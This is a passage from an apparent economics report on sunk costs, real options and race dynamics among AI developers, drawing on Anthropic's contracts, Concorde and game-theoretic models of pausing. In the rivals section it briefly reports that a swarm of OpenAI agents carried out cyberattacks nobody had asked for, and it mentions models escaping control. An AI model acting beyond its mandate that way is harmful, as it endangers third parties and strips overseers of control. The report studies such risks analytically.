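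About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments belongs to agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But some of those conditions depend on suppliers obtaining financing or regulatory approval, so Anthropic can't necessarily leave whenever it likes. If all those agreements fell through, about $682 billion would remain.

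Contracts like these can mean that a company should finish a project it would otherwise be right to stop. Suppose that in case B, where the developer should stop, the 2 billion dollars needed to finish is rent it must pay anyway, for processors it has no other use for. The remaining cost is then zero, so continuing is worth 0.5, the full value of the model. Stopping is still worth −1, so an unbiased developer finishes the model.

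Usually, though, the developer would have another use for the processors. If that use would earn more than 1.5 billion, the developer should stop after all, because finishing the model would mean giving up that income. Anthropic seems to have such uses. According to KSL, it told investors that the supply of computing power would be the main limit on demand for AI. Rijo reports that in the third quarter of 2026 it also spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts. If it paused training a new model, it could use the processors to serve customers or rent fewer at short notice.

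If Anthropic halted research for a long time, it might not have enough other uses for all the computing it has ordered, and many processors could sit idle. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company spent $9.7 billion in the first half of the year on computing for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers.

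The bigger danger is losing customers. Kahn points out that many can cut their usage or cancel with little or no notice, and Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. If stopping work on new models drove customers away and the company then failed to pay its suppliers, the cost of that failure would be a true exit cost.

This becomes more serious the longer the halt lasts. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the 12 months after September 2026, and Sean puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion. It could make that year's payments without any revenue, although it would also have salaries and other bills. But by the end of 2030 the commitments come to $447.5 billion, which it could not pay from savings. The contracts are therefore a weak reason to reject pausing training for a few months,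 while customers keep paying for existing models, but a much better commercial reason not to leave the business.

They also excuse only what the company has already promised. Between the September draft and the November filing, the minimum owed to Google rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion, and the minimum owed to Microsoft from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. Anthropic could still have avoided these increases when it agreed to them. In December 2025, EconoTimes reports, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a forward-looking reason for making such promises. The company has to order capacity years before it knows the demand, and it may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little. Amodei said the company planned for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it could still pay if demand fell short.

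### Concorde's missing exit clause

In November 1962, France and Britain agreed to build Concorde under a treaty that gave neither country a right to withdraw. When a new British government wanted to cancel in 1964, its lawyers warned that France could sue at the International Court of Justice, and Britain stayed in. Concorde is nonetheless the standard example of a government spending more on a project because it has already spent so much. In the usual account, which Baliga and Ely give, the two countries kept investing after they knew that the aircraft would be unprofitable.

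The treaty explains much of that decision. To use illustrative figures, if finishing the aircraft would have lost Britain £100 million and leaving would have cost it £200 million in damages, staying was cheaper, whatever it had already spent. A government doesn't need to be certain of losing in court for the risk to matter. Britain also had to consider how France would respond in other negotiations.

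But damages would only have transferred money from Britain to France, so the treaty could make it rational for Britain to continue without making it rational for the two countries together. The treaty also didn't stop them from cancelling by agreement. The reasons they never did so before the aircraft entered service in 1976 must instead be jobs, national prestige and French determination, and perhaps sunk-cost bias as well.

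Baliga and Ely's theory of memory does not fit Britain's part in the Concorde project. They mention supersonic jets as the kind of large project for which a high sunk cost should encourage investors. But according to the account Gwern quotes, the British government already regarded Concorde as a commercial disaster, so it did not need to guess the aircraft's value from its cost.

At least one important decision in the project that gave the "Concorde fallacy" its name had a good forward-looking explanation. The missing exit clause is still a poor defence of the whole project, because the governments wrote the treaty themselves. Companies that sign contracts they can't cancel are in the same position, but next time they can ask for terms that make halting cheaper.

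### Paying to find out

Even a project that will probably fail can be worth continuing for a while if the next step will show whether it is going to fail. This reasoning treats the project as a real option, which is the right but not the obligation to take a later step after learning more.

Suppose that finishing a model costs 2 billion dollars. The model will be worth 8 billion with a probability of 20% and nothing otherwise, and there is no exit cost. Committing the full amount now is worth

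0.2 × 8 − 2 = −0.4,

so the developer should stop. But suppose it can pay 1 billion for a trial that reveals whether the model will work, and pay the other 1 billion only if the answer is yes. The project is then worth

−1 + 0.2 × (8 − 1) = +0.4.

The difference of 0.8 billion comes from avoiding the second payment in the 80% of cases where the news is bad. The chance of success and the total price of finishing are unchanged, so the developer gains only because it can decide later.

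The company is making the right commercial decision by putting another billion into the project, even though the project has a four-in-five chance of failing. An outsider might well call this escalation, and it does meet this report's definition if the company has just had bad news.

The trial has to be informative. If it always recognised a good model but passed half of the bad ones, the developer would waste the second billion on 40% of all projects, and the gain of 0.4 would disappear. The model also needs a high enough chance of working, because even a perfect trial is worth its price of 1 billion only if that chance is more than one in seven. A developer that has already run several disappointing trials should have lowered its estimate each time, and that estimate may now be one in seven or less.

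### Staying in an uncertain industry

Some evidence suggests that companies behave as though they understood this. *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit* (O'Brien and Folta, 2009) treats the option as the chance to benefit if a struggling industry recovers. A company that leaves would have to pay to get back in.

Suppose a company would lose 1 million dollars by staying in a business for a year, after which there is an even chance that the business will be worth 6 million. Staying is worth −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2 million. Leaving now and returning only if conditions improve is worth 0.5 × (6 − K), where K is the cost of getting back in. The company should stay if K is more than 2 million, and leave and wait if it is less.

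O'Brien and Folta conclude that attention to sunk costs is "entirely rational". That is a little misleading, because K, the cost of entering again, is a future cost. The company's original entry cost is useful only for estimating K, and if entry has become cheaper, the company should use the new price.

O'Brien and Folta predicted that uncertainty would discourage companies from leaving an industry mainly where sunk costs are high. They tested this on 167,795 yearly records of business units belonging to 16,447 US-listed companies, from 1985 to 2003. About 2.4% of the units left their industry each year. They measured uncertainty by how much share prices moved in each industry. They could not observe sunk costs directly, so they relied on signs such as heavy spending on research, which is hard to resell, and a lack of similar businesses elsewhere in the company.

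Where these signs indicated high sunk costs, the predicted chance of leaving was about 93% lower in a very unstable industry (the 95th percentile of uncertainty) than in a very stable one (the 5th). Where they indicated low sunk costs, uncertainty slightly raised the chance of leaving. The results were similar or stronger when O'Brien and Folta counted only exits by units that were losing money.

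They argue that the sunk-cost fallacy can't easily explain this pattern, because attachment to past spending should also stop companies from leaving stable industries. They also doubt that managers were using uncertainty as an excuse, since managers could do that whether sunk costs were high or low. But managers with sunk-cost bias would want an excuse most when they had sunk a lot of money, and would find one most easily when the future was unclear, which would produce the same pattern. Companies that spend heavily on research may also be more optimistic about uncertain technologies. The study is good evidence that sunk costs and uncertainty together keep companies from leaving, but weaker evidence that they were right to stay.

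One of their examples, Intel's exit from the memory chip market in 1985, is useful for thinking about AI. Intel had invested heavily in memory chips and the industry's future was uncertain, but it had little to lose by leaving because it could move its factories and researchers to microprocessors. An AI developer that stops training one model can likewise keep its staff, its processors and a copy of the unfinished work. The cost of resuming may then be small, which would make the option argument much weaker against a pause than against leaving the industry. O'Brien and Folta would add that companies competing through innovation fall behind while they are away. How much that matters depends on whether rivals carry on.

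### Options that nobody uses

The calculation that turned −0.4 into +0.4 assumed that the developer would stop after bad news. Let q be the probability that it really would. If it doesn't stop, it pays the second billion for nothing, and so the project is worth

−0.4 + 0.8q.

This is positive only if q is more than one half. A developer that has an even chance of finding some reason to continue gains nothing from the trial.

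Sunk-cost bias can make the option worthless. Suppose the developer had already spent 6 billion dollars before paying for the trial. After a bad result it has spent 7 billion, and finishing a worthless model costs 1 billion more. In the model of the bias used earlier, the developer will finish if 7λ exceeds 1, so a weight of about 15 cents on each past dollar is enough. Its board might approve the trial for a good reason, that the project can still be stopped, but then continue after a bad result. The option argument therefore can't clear a company of suspicion of bias, because it only works if the company is not too biased to stop.

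Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal raised a related objection in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004). In business, bad news is seldom conclusive. A product that has failed to find a market may find one next year, and managers can change its purpose along the way, so the project may never plainly fail. In a reply, Asghar Zardkoohi asked whether real options lead to escalation of commitment. They easily could if managers were free to describe each new payment as the price of learning more.

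O'Brien and Folta accept that people have applied the idea too broadly and often can't value such options precisely, but they argue that it still describes how managers behave. Their data give this some support, since high sunk costs did not necessarily keep companies in an industry when uncertainty was low. But the data don't show what a particular company did once bad news settled its own doubts, which is the question here. A developer has a stronger claim to be holding an option if it wrote down in advance which result would make it stop.

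### Harm that nobody can undo

The example so far has assumed that the worst the trial can do is lose the money it cost. If the trial also has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, its expected value falls by $1 billion, from +$0.4 billion to −$0.6 billion, and stopping becomes the better choice. Stopping is better whenever the chance of that damage is above 0.4%.

The project's value depends on which step is dangerous. If the trial were safe and only a finished model could cause the disaster, the developer would run the risk only in the 20% of cases where the trial succeeded. The expected damage would be 0.2 billion, and the project would still be worth +0.2 billion. So a developer that says it is continuing to learn about a danger needs to show that the learning is safe enough. Training a more capable model to find out whether it can escape control might not be safe enough.

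If the damage would all fall on other people, though, the trial is still worth +0.4 to the company.

Stopping for now can also keep options open. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point in 1974 about the development of natural areas. A society that leaves a forest standing can still decide later whether to cut it down, a choice it loses once the forest is gone. If it expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, it should cut it down now only if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs by enough to justify giving up that choice.

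The same reasoning applies to the dangerous trial. Suppose a year of safety research would reveal for certain whether the disaster would happen. The developer could wait, abandon the project in the 1% of cases where the disaster would happen, and run the trial in the other 99%. Before counting the cost of the delay, waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.4 billion dollars, compared with zero for giving up and −0.6 for going ahead at once. In this example, people who want to learn more should favour a pause.

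Real safety research won't give such a definite answer, and a less reliable answer would be worth less. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance to patients who die before a useful drug arrives, which the calculation should include. Waiting remains the best choice as long as its total cost is less than the roughly 0.4 billion it is worth. That cost will be higher if a rival goes ahead in the meantime.

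## Rivals who would carry on

A developer willing to wait for safety research still has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. If one of them carries on, the developer may lose customers and influence, and somebody will build the dangerous model anyway. This reason to continue depends only on future consequences, so it would be just as strong if the developer had spent nothing so far.

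Some of these companies' leaders reason this way in public. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard.

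### Two games

Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause, without knowing what the other will do. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue. A company that pauses alone gets 0. The payoff for continuing alone determines which game they are playing.

| One company's payoff | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing (either game) | 3 | 0 |
| Continuing in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
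| Continuing in the assurance game | 2 | 1 |

If the rival pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 3p on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, continuing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than pausing. Both companies therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. In the assurance game, where each side prefers to pause if it is confident that the other will, continuing is worth only 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pausing is then better if 3p > 1 + p, which is true when p is greater than one half.

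A rival's promise to slow down is useless in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because a company that believes it still does best by continuing. In an assurance game, a believable promise is enough to make slowing down the better choice. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither will slow down without some assurance about the other. But companies that need only assurance are in an assurance game. Hassabis's and Amodei's statements also fit that game, though a chief executive risks little by making them.

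A company's best choice depends heavily on who would suffer in a disaster. If both companies in the prisoner's dilemma face an expected loss of h when either continues, a company that continues alone gets 4 − h. If its rival continues, a company loses h whatever it does, so it can prevent the loss only by pausing when the rival also pauses. Pausing is then better if p is above 1/h. With h = 2, the threshold is one half, as in the assurance game. If the disaster would hurt only the public, h is zero and the companies are still in a prisoner's dilemma.

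This assumes that a second developer adds nothing to the danger. If each company that continues adds a separate expected loss of 2 for both companies, a company does better to pause whatever its rival does, because pausing gives up 1 and prevents a loss of 2. Either assumption could be right for AI. The most advanced model may be the most likely to escape control, whoever builds it, but any developer's systems can cause an accident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, and that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

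The size of a company's lead also matters. A company that pauses alone gets 0 only if pausing makes it fall behind. If its lead is longer than the pause, it might get 2 instead, which is more than the 1 it would get if both companies continued. In the assurance game, it should then pause whatever it expects its rival to do.

Being able to check on a rival raises p when the rival really has paused. It can also sustain a pause in the prisoner's dilemma if the companies can change course later. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and both companies have agreed to pause for a year. A company that secretly continues gains 1 a month until the other notices and resumes work, then loses 2 a month. It comes out ahead only if it goes unnoticed for more than eight of the twelve months.

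Writers on competition between countries disagree about which game describes it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, assuming that countries value relative capability over absolute safety. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. They argue that racing is so dangerous that a country would not want to do it alone. The disagreement is about the payoffs, mainly how likely the winner is to survive.

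### Models of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models how much care developers take when they can't stop at all. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

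Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But with n teams it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en),

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

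If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. When it leads the second team by Δ (delta), it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2, which means capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping all precautions.

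| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 45% |

More teams and more information usually make disaster more likely in both columns. But when each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Extra teams can therefore make the race safer if capability matters enough. At low μ and low enmity, the race can also be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

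The warning about information applies to knowing how capable a rival is. Knowing whether a rival has stopped is different, because a company can respond to it. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep developing until they choose to stop for good, and the risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm. If another month of work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still, and carries a 2% risk of ending both firms' profits, the firm should continue. Once the monthly risk exceeds the gain, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop by this point, because the first to stop knows the other will follow.

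If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing. When trust is so low that each firm thinks its rival would probably never stop, both always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. Better monitoring can make things worse at this level of trust, because a firm that will quickly find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. If detection becomes fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again.

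Most proposals for AI involve slowing down, which a company can reverse. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms choose any speed from zero to the maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and that safety research advances at half the maximum speed. Keeping pace with safety research, or "pacing", then lowers their profit growth by 10 percentage points a year, so both do better by pacing if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 10% a year. Only racing is stable at low risk, both are stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so they may race at a level of risk that the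 public would never accept. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models' capabilities until release.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries of unequal strength, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a country races. When the two are nearly level and expect only modest harm from losing control, both race. If they expect great enough harm, both pause without needing to trust each other. Between these levels, they may need mutual trust to pause, or the leader may pause while the weaker country races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a stable moratorium are limited at present but becoming more likely as people take the risk more seriously.

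People behaved similarly in a laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where players who fell behind were more inclined to take risks. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which put AI models through the same game, sets out the rules. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company will lose everything at the end. Two companies that always play safe can expect 59 points each, including half of a 100-point prize. A company that always takes risks against a safe rival can expect about 122 if it survives. Taking risks therefore gives a higher expected score unless the chance of losing everything is above 51.5%. Above 92.1%, playing safe is better whatever the rival does. Between these figures, each company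 does best by making the same choice as its rival.

The prize makes it harder to stay careful when a rival takes risks. A company that plays safe against such a rival earns about 5.4 points. If it takes risks too and survives, it earns 68, including 50 for its half of the prize. The prize therefore raises the chance of losing everything above which playing safe against that rival is better, from 70% to 92.1%. These figures are no guide to the real odds for AI, but they show why claims about the winner's gains deserve as much scrutiny as claims about the danger.

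### The argument as its holders state it

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI research done by AI could outrun human understanding and control. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

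John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. His reason fits the assurance game well. If every company privately wants a joint slowdown but thinks the others don't, a public list of names can raise each company's estimate of p, although it doesn't commit anyone to slow down.

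The argument about China is less hopeful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. In the games' terms, Bessent puts p at zero and the payoff for a lone pauser very low. If both estimates are right, continuing is the better choice in either game.

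Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei argued that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more than that, he argued, Chinese projects could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies had avoided, and give China military dominance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

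People on the other side make the same argument, so each side carries on partly because the other does. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, says he expects AI to surpass his own specialist work within about a year. But if he slacked off, he writes, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also says he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone.

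### How much time a lead buys

If a rival keeps working at its usual speed, a company that is three months ahead can pause for three months before the rival catches up. Among American companies, the leader has little time to pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that these companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which is why he considers a six-week delay very substantial.

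A lead measured in months may understate how much the United States can slow down without falling behind China, because it may be able to rebuild that lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American developer might have 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates could make its research about 1.9 times as fast. If so, it could work at 53% of its full speed without losing any of its lead, or halt for three months and regain the lost ground in a little over three more.

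The estimate of 1.9 is rough, and the advantage would shrink if export controls failed. Parrack acknowledges that theft could also wipe out a lead overnight, and some copying already happens. According to The Decoder, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude, in order to reproduce its capabilities. Copying weakens the case for racing as well as the case for relying on a lead. If half of a rival's progress came from copying the leader, a leader that stopped for a year would lose only about six months of its lead. *America First*, an essay that describes its own argument as speculation, suggests measuring how much each foreign model depends on what American models have already made public. Without that figure, nobody can say how much China would slow down if American companies did.

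Amodei and Lifland disagree more about how hard the safety problem is than about China. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. Lifland accepts that a unilateral slowdown can't last that long, but concludes that the United States should pause first to show China that it is serious, negotiate, and resume only if the talks fail.

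Using up the whole lead could also make the leader less careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is Δ/e when capabilities are public, so a leader that lets its advantage shrink to nothing takes no precautions. A slowdown that brings two rivals level, without any agreement between them, could postpone the most reckless part of the race instead of preventing it.

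### Rivals who respond

Bessent's argument assumes that China's behaviour is fixed, but China may be racing partly because the United States is. An American lead might also provoke China, so racing could increase the risk of war as well as of unsafe AI. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

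Amodei's proposal shows how hard it is to be cautious and competitive at once. He wanted international coordination, but he also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China. China's commerce ministry criticised his essay, and Stan (2026) reported the dispute in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. For the United States, restricting chips could preserve the lead that would let it slow down without falling behind. But China may see the restrictions as an attempt to make that lead permanent, and so think the United States less likely ever to pause.

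A rival may respond to a pause by racing rather than slowing down. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the weaker country sometimes races because the stronger one has paused. An American pause would show how China responds, but might leave the United States worse off if China raced. The risk is smaller if the pause is short and China can observe it, and greater if the pause is long enough to give up most of the American lead.

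### Exaggerating the rival

A company can also understand the game correctly but misjudge p, the probability that its rival will pause. Suppose two companies are in the assurance game, and each would pause with probability 0.7 but believes that the other's probability is only 0.4. Each then calculates that pausing is worth 1.2 and continuing 1.4, so a company that acts on its belief continues. With the correct probability, pausing is worth 2.1 and continuing 1.7. If both companies act on the low estimate, each sees the other continue and concludes that its estimate was right.

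The threat of losing to China may be exaggerated. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the contest in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Bauschard complains that people who talk of a "lead" rarely specify whether they mean test scores, factories, weapons or something else, or explain how a slightly better model would bring military domination. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules under discussion would cost the United States perhaps 1–2%, compared with its tenfold advantage in computing power. That estimate covers ordinary safety rules, not a long pause, but companies and their allies often cite the race as an argument against both.

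The opposite mistake is also possible. China has capable developers, and its government keeps its plans private, so it could be further ahead than outsiders think. That uncertainty is a good reason to be cautious about a unilateral pause, but it doesn't justify setting p at zero.

### What a careful developer adds

Some developers argue that if somebody is going to build the technology, it is better for a careful company to build it first. Whether this justifies continuing depends on how much more careful the company is and how much its participation speeds everyone up. Suppose that continuing raises a company's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, and that its AI would cause a disaster with probability 10%, compared with 15% for a rival's. The company's better chance of being first then reduces the overall risk by 1.5 points. But if the extra competition adds 2 points of risk whoever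 wins, continuing raises the overall risk by half a point.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is on the wrong side of this balance because its race towards superintelligence induces others to race, while its own safety standards remain far too low. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI act as people intend), defends the company's efforts but, as Axios reports, says that it does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. If he is right, it may make little difference whether the winner is careful or careless.

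Amodei replies that Anthropic makes its competitors safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. The effect is plausible, but the evidence is his own account. Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", and that a company can still influence others from behind, though less powerfully. A careful developer could therefore slow down without giving up all its influence. To justify staying ahead, it would have to show that being first adds enough safety to make up for the acceleration.

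### A convenient argument

The appeal to rivals suits a company that wants to continue for other reasons. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times quotes an analyst who makes a similar charge about Amodei's proposals on China, though the newspaper has an obvious interest of its own. The legal publication Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist who used the race with China to argue against separate AI rules in each American state.

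A company that profits from continuing may still have a dangerous rival, so its profit motive does not show that its argument is false. But in both games, each company gets 3 if everyone pauses and 1 if everyone continues, so a company that continues only because of its rivals should welcome a rule that binds them all. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

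A company could object that a state law does not bind Chinese developers. The objection is fair if the law would make the company lose much of its lead over them, but poor if the law requires an audit that would hardly slow it down. If the rivals it fears are American, the objection can't excuse refusing to accept the same limits as they do.

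## Reputation, careers and funding inside organisations

Even without pressure from rivals, a company may continue a project it should stop, because the project's managers have their own interests to protect. If they cancel it, they could lose a promotion or their reputation for good judgement, while most of the money wasted by continuing belongs to shareholders.

### Switching as a confession

In the model of Kanodia and colleagues, managers want to protect a reputation for foresight. Each manager chooses between two projects, one of which will run into a problem. Those who foresee the problem choose the other project. The rest guess, and half of them guess wrong. These managers discover their mistake once work has begun and can still switch, at a cost that Kanodia and colleagues assume is worth paying. Talented managers are more likely to foresee the problem, but nobody, including the managers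 themselves, knows for certain who is talented.

Suppose that 50 of 100 managers are talented, and that 80% of the talented managers and 40% of the others foresee the problem.

| Number of managers | Talented | Not talented | Share who are talented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresaw the problem | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Missed it but guessed right | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Missed it and guessed wrong | 5 | 15 | 25% |

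An employer who learns that a manager missed the problem should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the manager is talented from 50% to 25%. If employers can see what each manager knew, they learn this whether or not the manager switches. Managers who missed the problem then switch, because continuing would not hide their mistake.

If that information is private, employers see only which projects a manager chose and what those projects earned. Switching then reveals a wrong first guess, because a manager who had foreseen the problem would have chosen the right project at the start. Managers who stay with their first project therefore look better. If all 20 who guessed wrong switch, 45 of the other 80 are talented, or 56%. If none of them switch, employers can't tell the managers apart, and the figure is 50%. Only 25% of those who guessed wrong are talented, so continuing raises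 employers' estimate of the chance that such a manager is talented by 25 to 31 percentage points.

Suppose each point is worth $24,000 in future pay. Hiding the mistake is then worth $600,000 to a manager if everyone else hides theirs, and $750,000 if everyone else admits it. Hiding is worth more when others are honest because their honesty improves the reputation of those who never switch. Managers never switch if they would gain less than $600,000 from it, and always switch if they would gain more than $750,000. Between those figures, some switch and others don't.

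The manager in case B who owns 0.1% of the shares would gain only $500,000 by stopping, and so would continue. The manager would be certain to stop only with a stake of more than 0.15%.

These figures assume that employers look only at whether a manager switched. In the full model they also see the profits, which makes hiding a mistake less rewarding but doesn't remove the temptation. Suppose a well-chosen project succeeds 80% of the time and a badly chosen one 20%, and nobody switches. A manager whose project fails then still has a 41% chance of being talented, because good projects sometimes fail too. A manager who switched would have only a 25% chance, so failing can be better for a career than correcting a mistake.

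The managers in the model own their first project, so they bear the whole cost of continuing with it. Salaried managers bear only a small part of that cost, so they should be more willing to continue.

### Whose reputation is at risk

Managers whose reputations are settled have much less to lose. If 98 of every 100 managers with a similar record are talented, missing the problem lowers the estimated chance that a manager is talented only to 94%. A celebrated founder should therefore find it easier to cancel a project than a newly promoted research director. Kanodia and colleagues also expect fewer such errors where talent makes little difference to pay.

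The behaviour they explain can easily look like sunk-cost bias. They suggest extending the model to longer projects, in which discovering a problem later reflects worse on a manager's talent. If managers have two chances to notice the problem before it becomes obvious to them, with the same odds each time, a manager who misses it twice has only a 10% chance of being talented. By then the company has also spent more, so managers would become less willing to switch as spending rose, even if none of them cared about the spending itself.

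Stopping damages a manager's reputation only if talented people are more likely to foresee the problem. The head of research at an AI developer could probably halt a model without losing reputation after a discovery that surprised the whole field. Halting it because of a danger that colleagues had been pointing out for a year would be more embarrassing. A manager may therefore find a familiar warning harder to act on than a new one, even if the familiar one is better supported.

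Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009) tested the idea experimentally in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*. They found that private information is a key factor in when people escalate, and suggested that organisations could reduce escalation by changing their incentives and who knows what. This supports the incentive explanation, since a simple attachment to past spending shouldn't depend on what other people know. It is weaker evidence against self-justification, because people may find it easier to admit a mistake to themselves when others can already see it.

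### Trusting people who persist

Sharing information with everyone may not be enough if people admire persistence even in a project they know is failing. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found some evidence that they do in *Staying the Course* (2021). In the first of three experiments, 429 American adults read about a chief executive whose company had finished 90% of the work on a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the chief executive completed the product anyway, and others that the chief executive cut the company's losses.

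Readers gave the chief executive who carried on higher average scores for integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and benevolence (3.65 against 3.35). The scores for ability were closer (4.13 against 3.97), and the difference may be due to chance. Finishing an inferior product did no visible harm to the chief executive's reputation for ability. Kanodia's managers carry on to seem able, but the chief executive in this experiment gained mainly by seeming honest and well-meaning.

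In the second experiment, 602 people each received a small sum and could send any part of it to a partner who had supposedly faced the same decision about the product. The experimenters tripled whatever they sent, and the partner could return some of it. On average, people sent 60% of their money to partners who had escalated and 47% to those who had not, which Dorison and colleagues calculate as a relative difference of 29%.

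That trust had some basis. In the third experiment, 1,589 people made the product decision themselves and then chose what share of any money they received to give back. Those who had escalated their commitment returned 35% and the others 31%, a relative difference that Dorison and colleagues put at 15%. People who persist may be slightly better partners without being better at judging when to stop a project.

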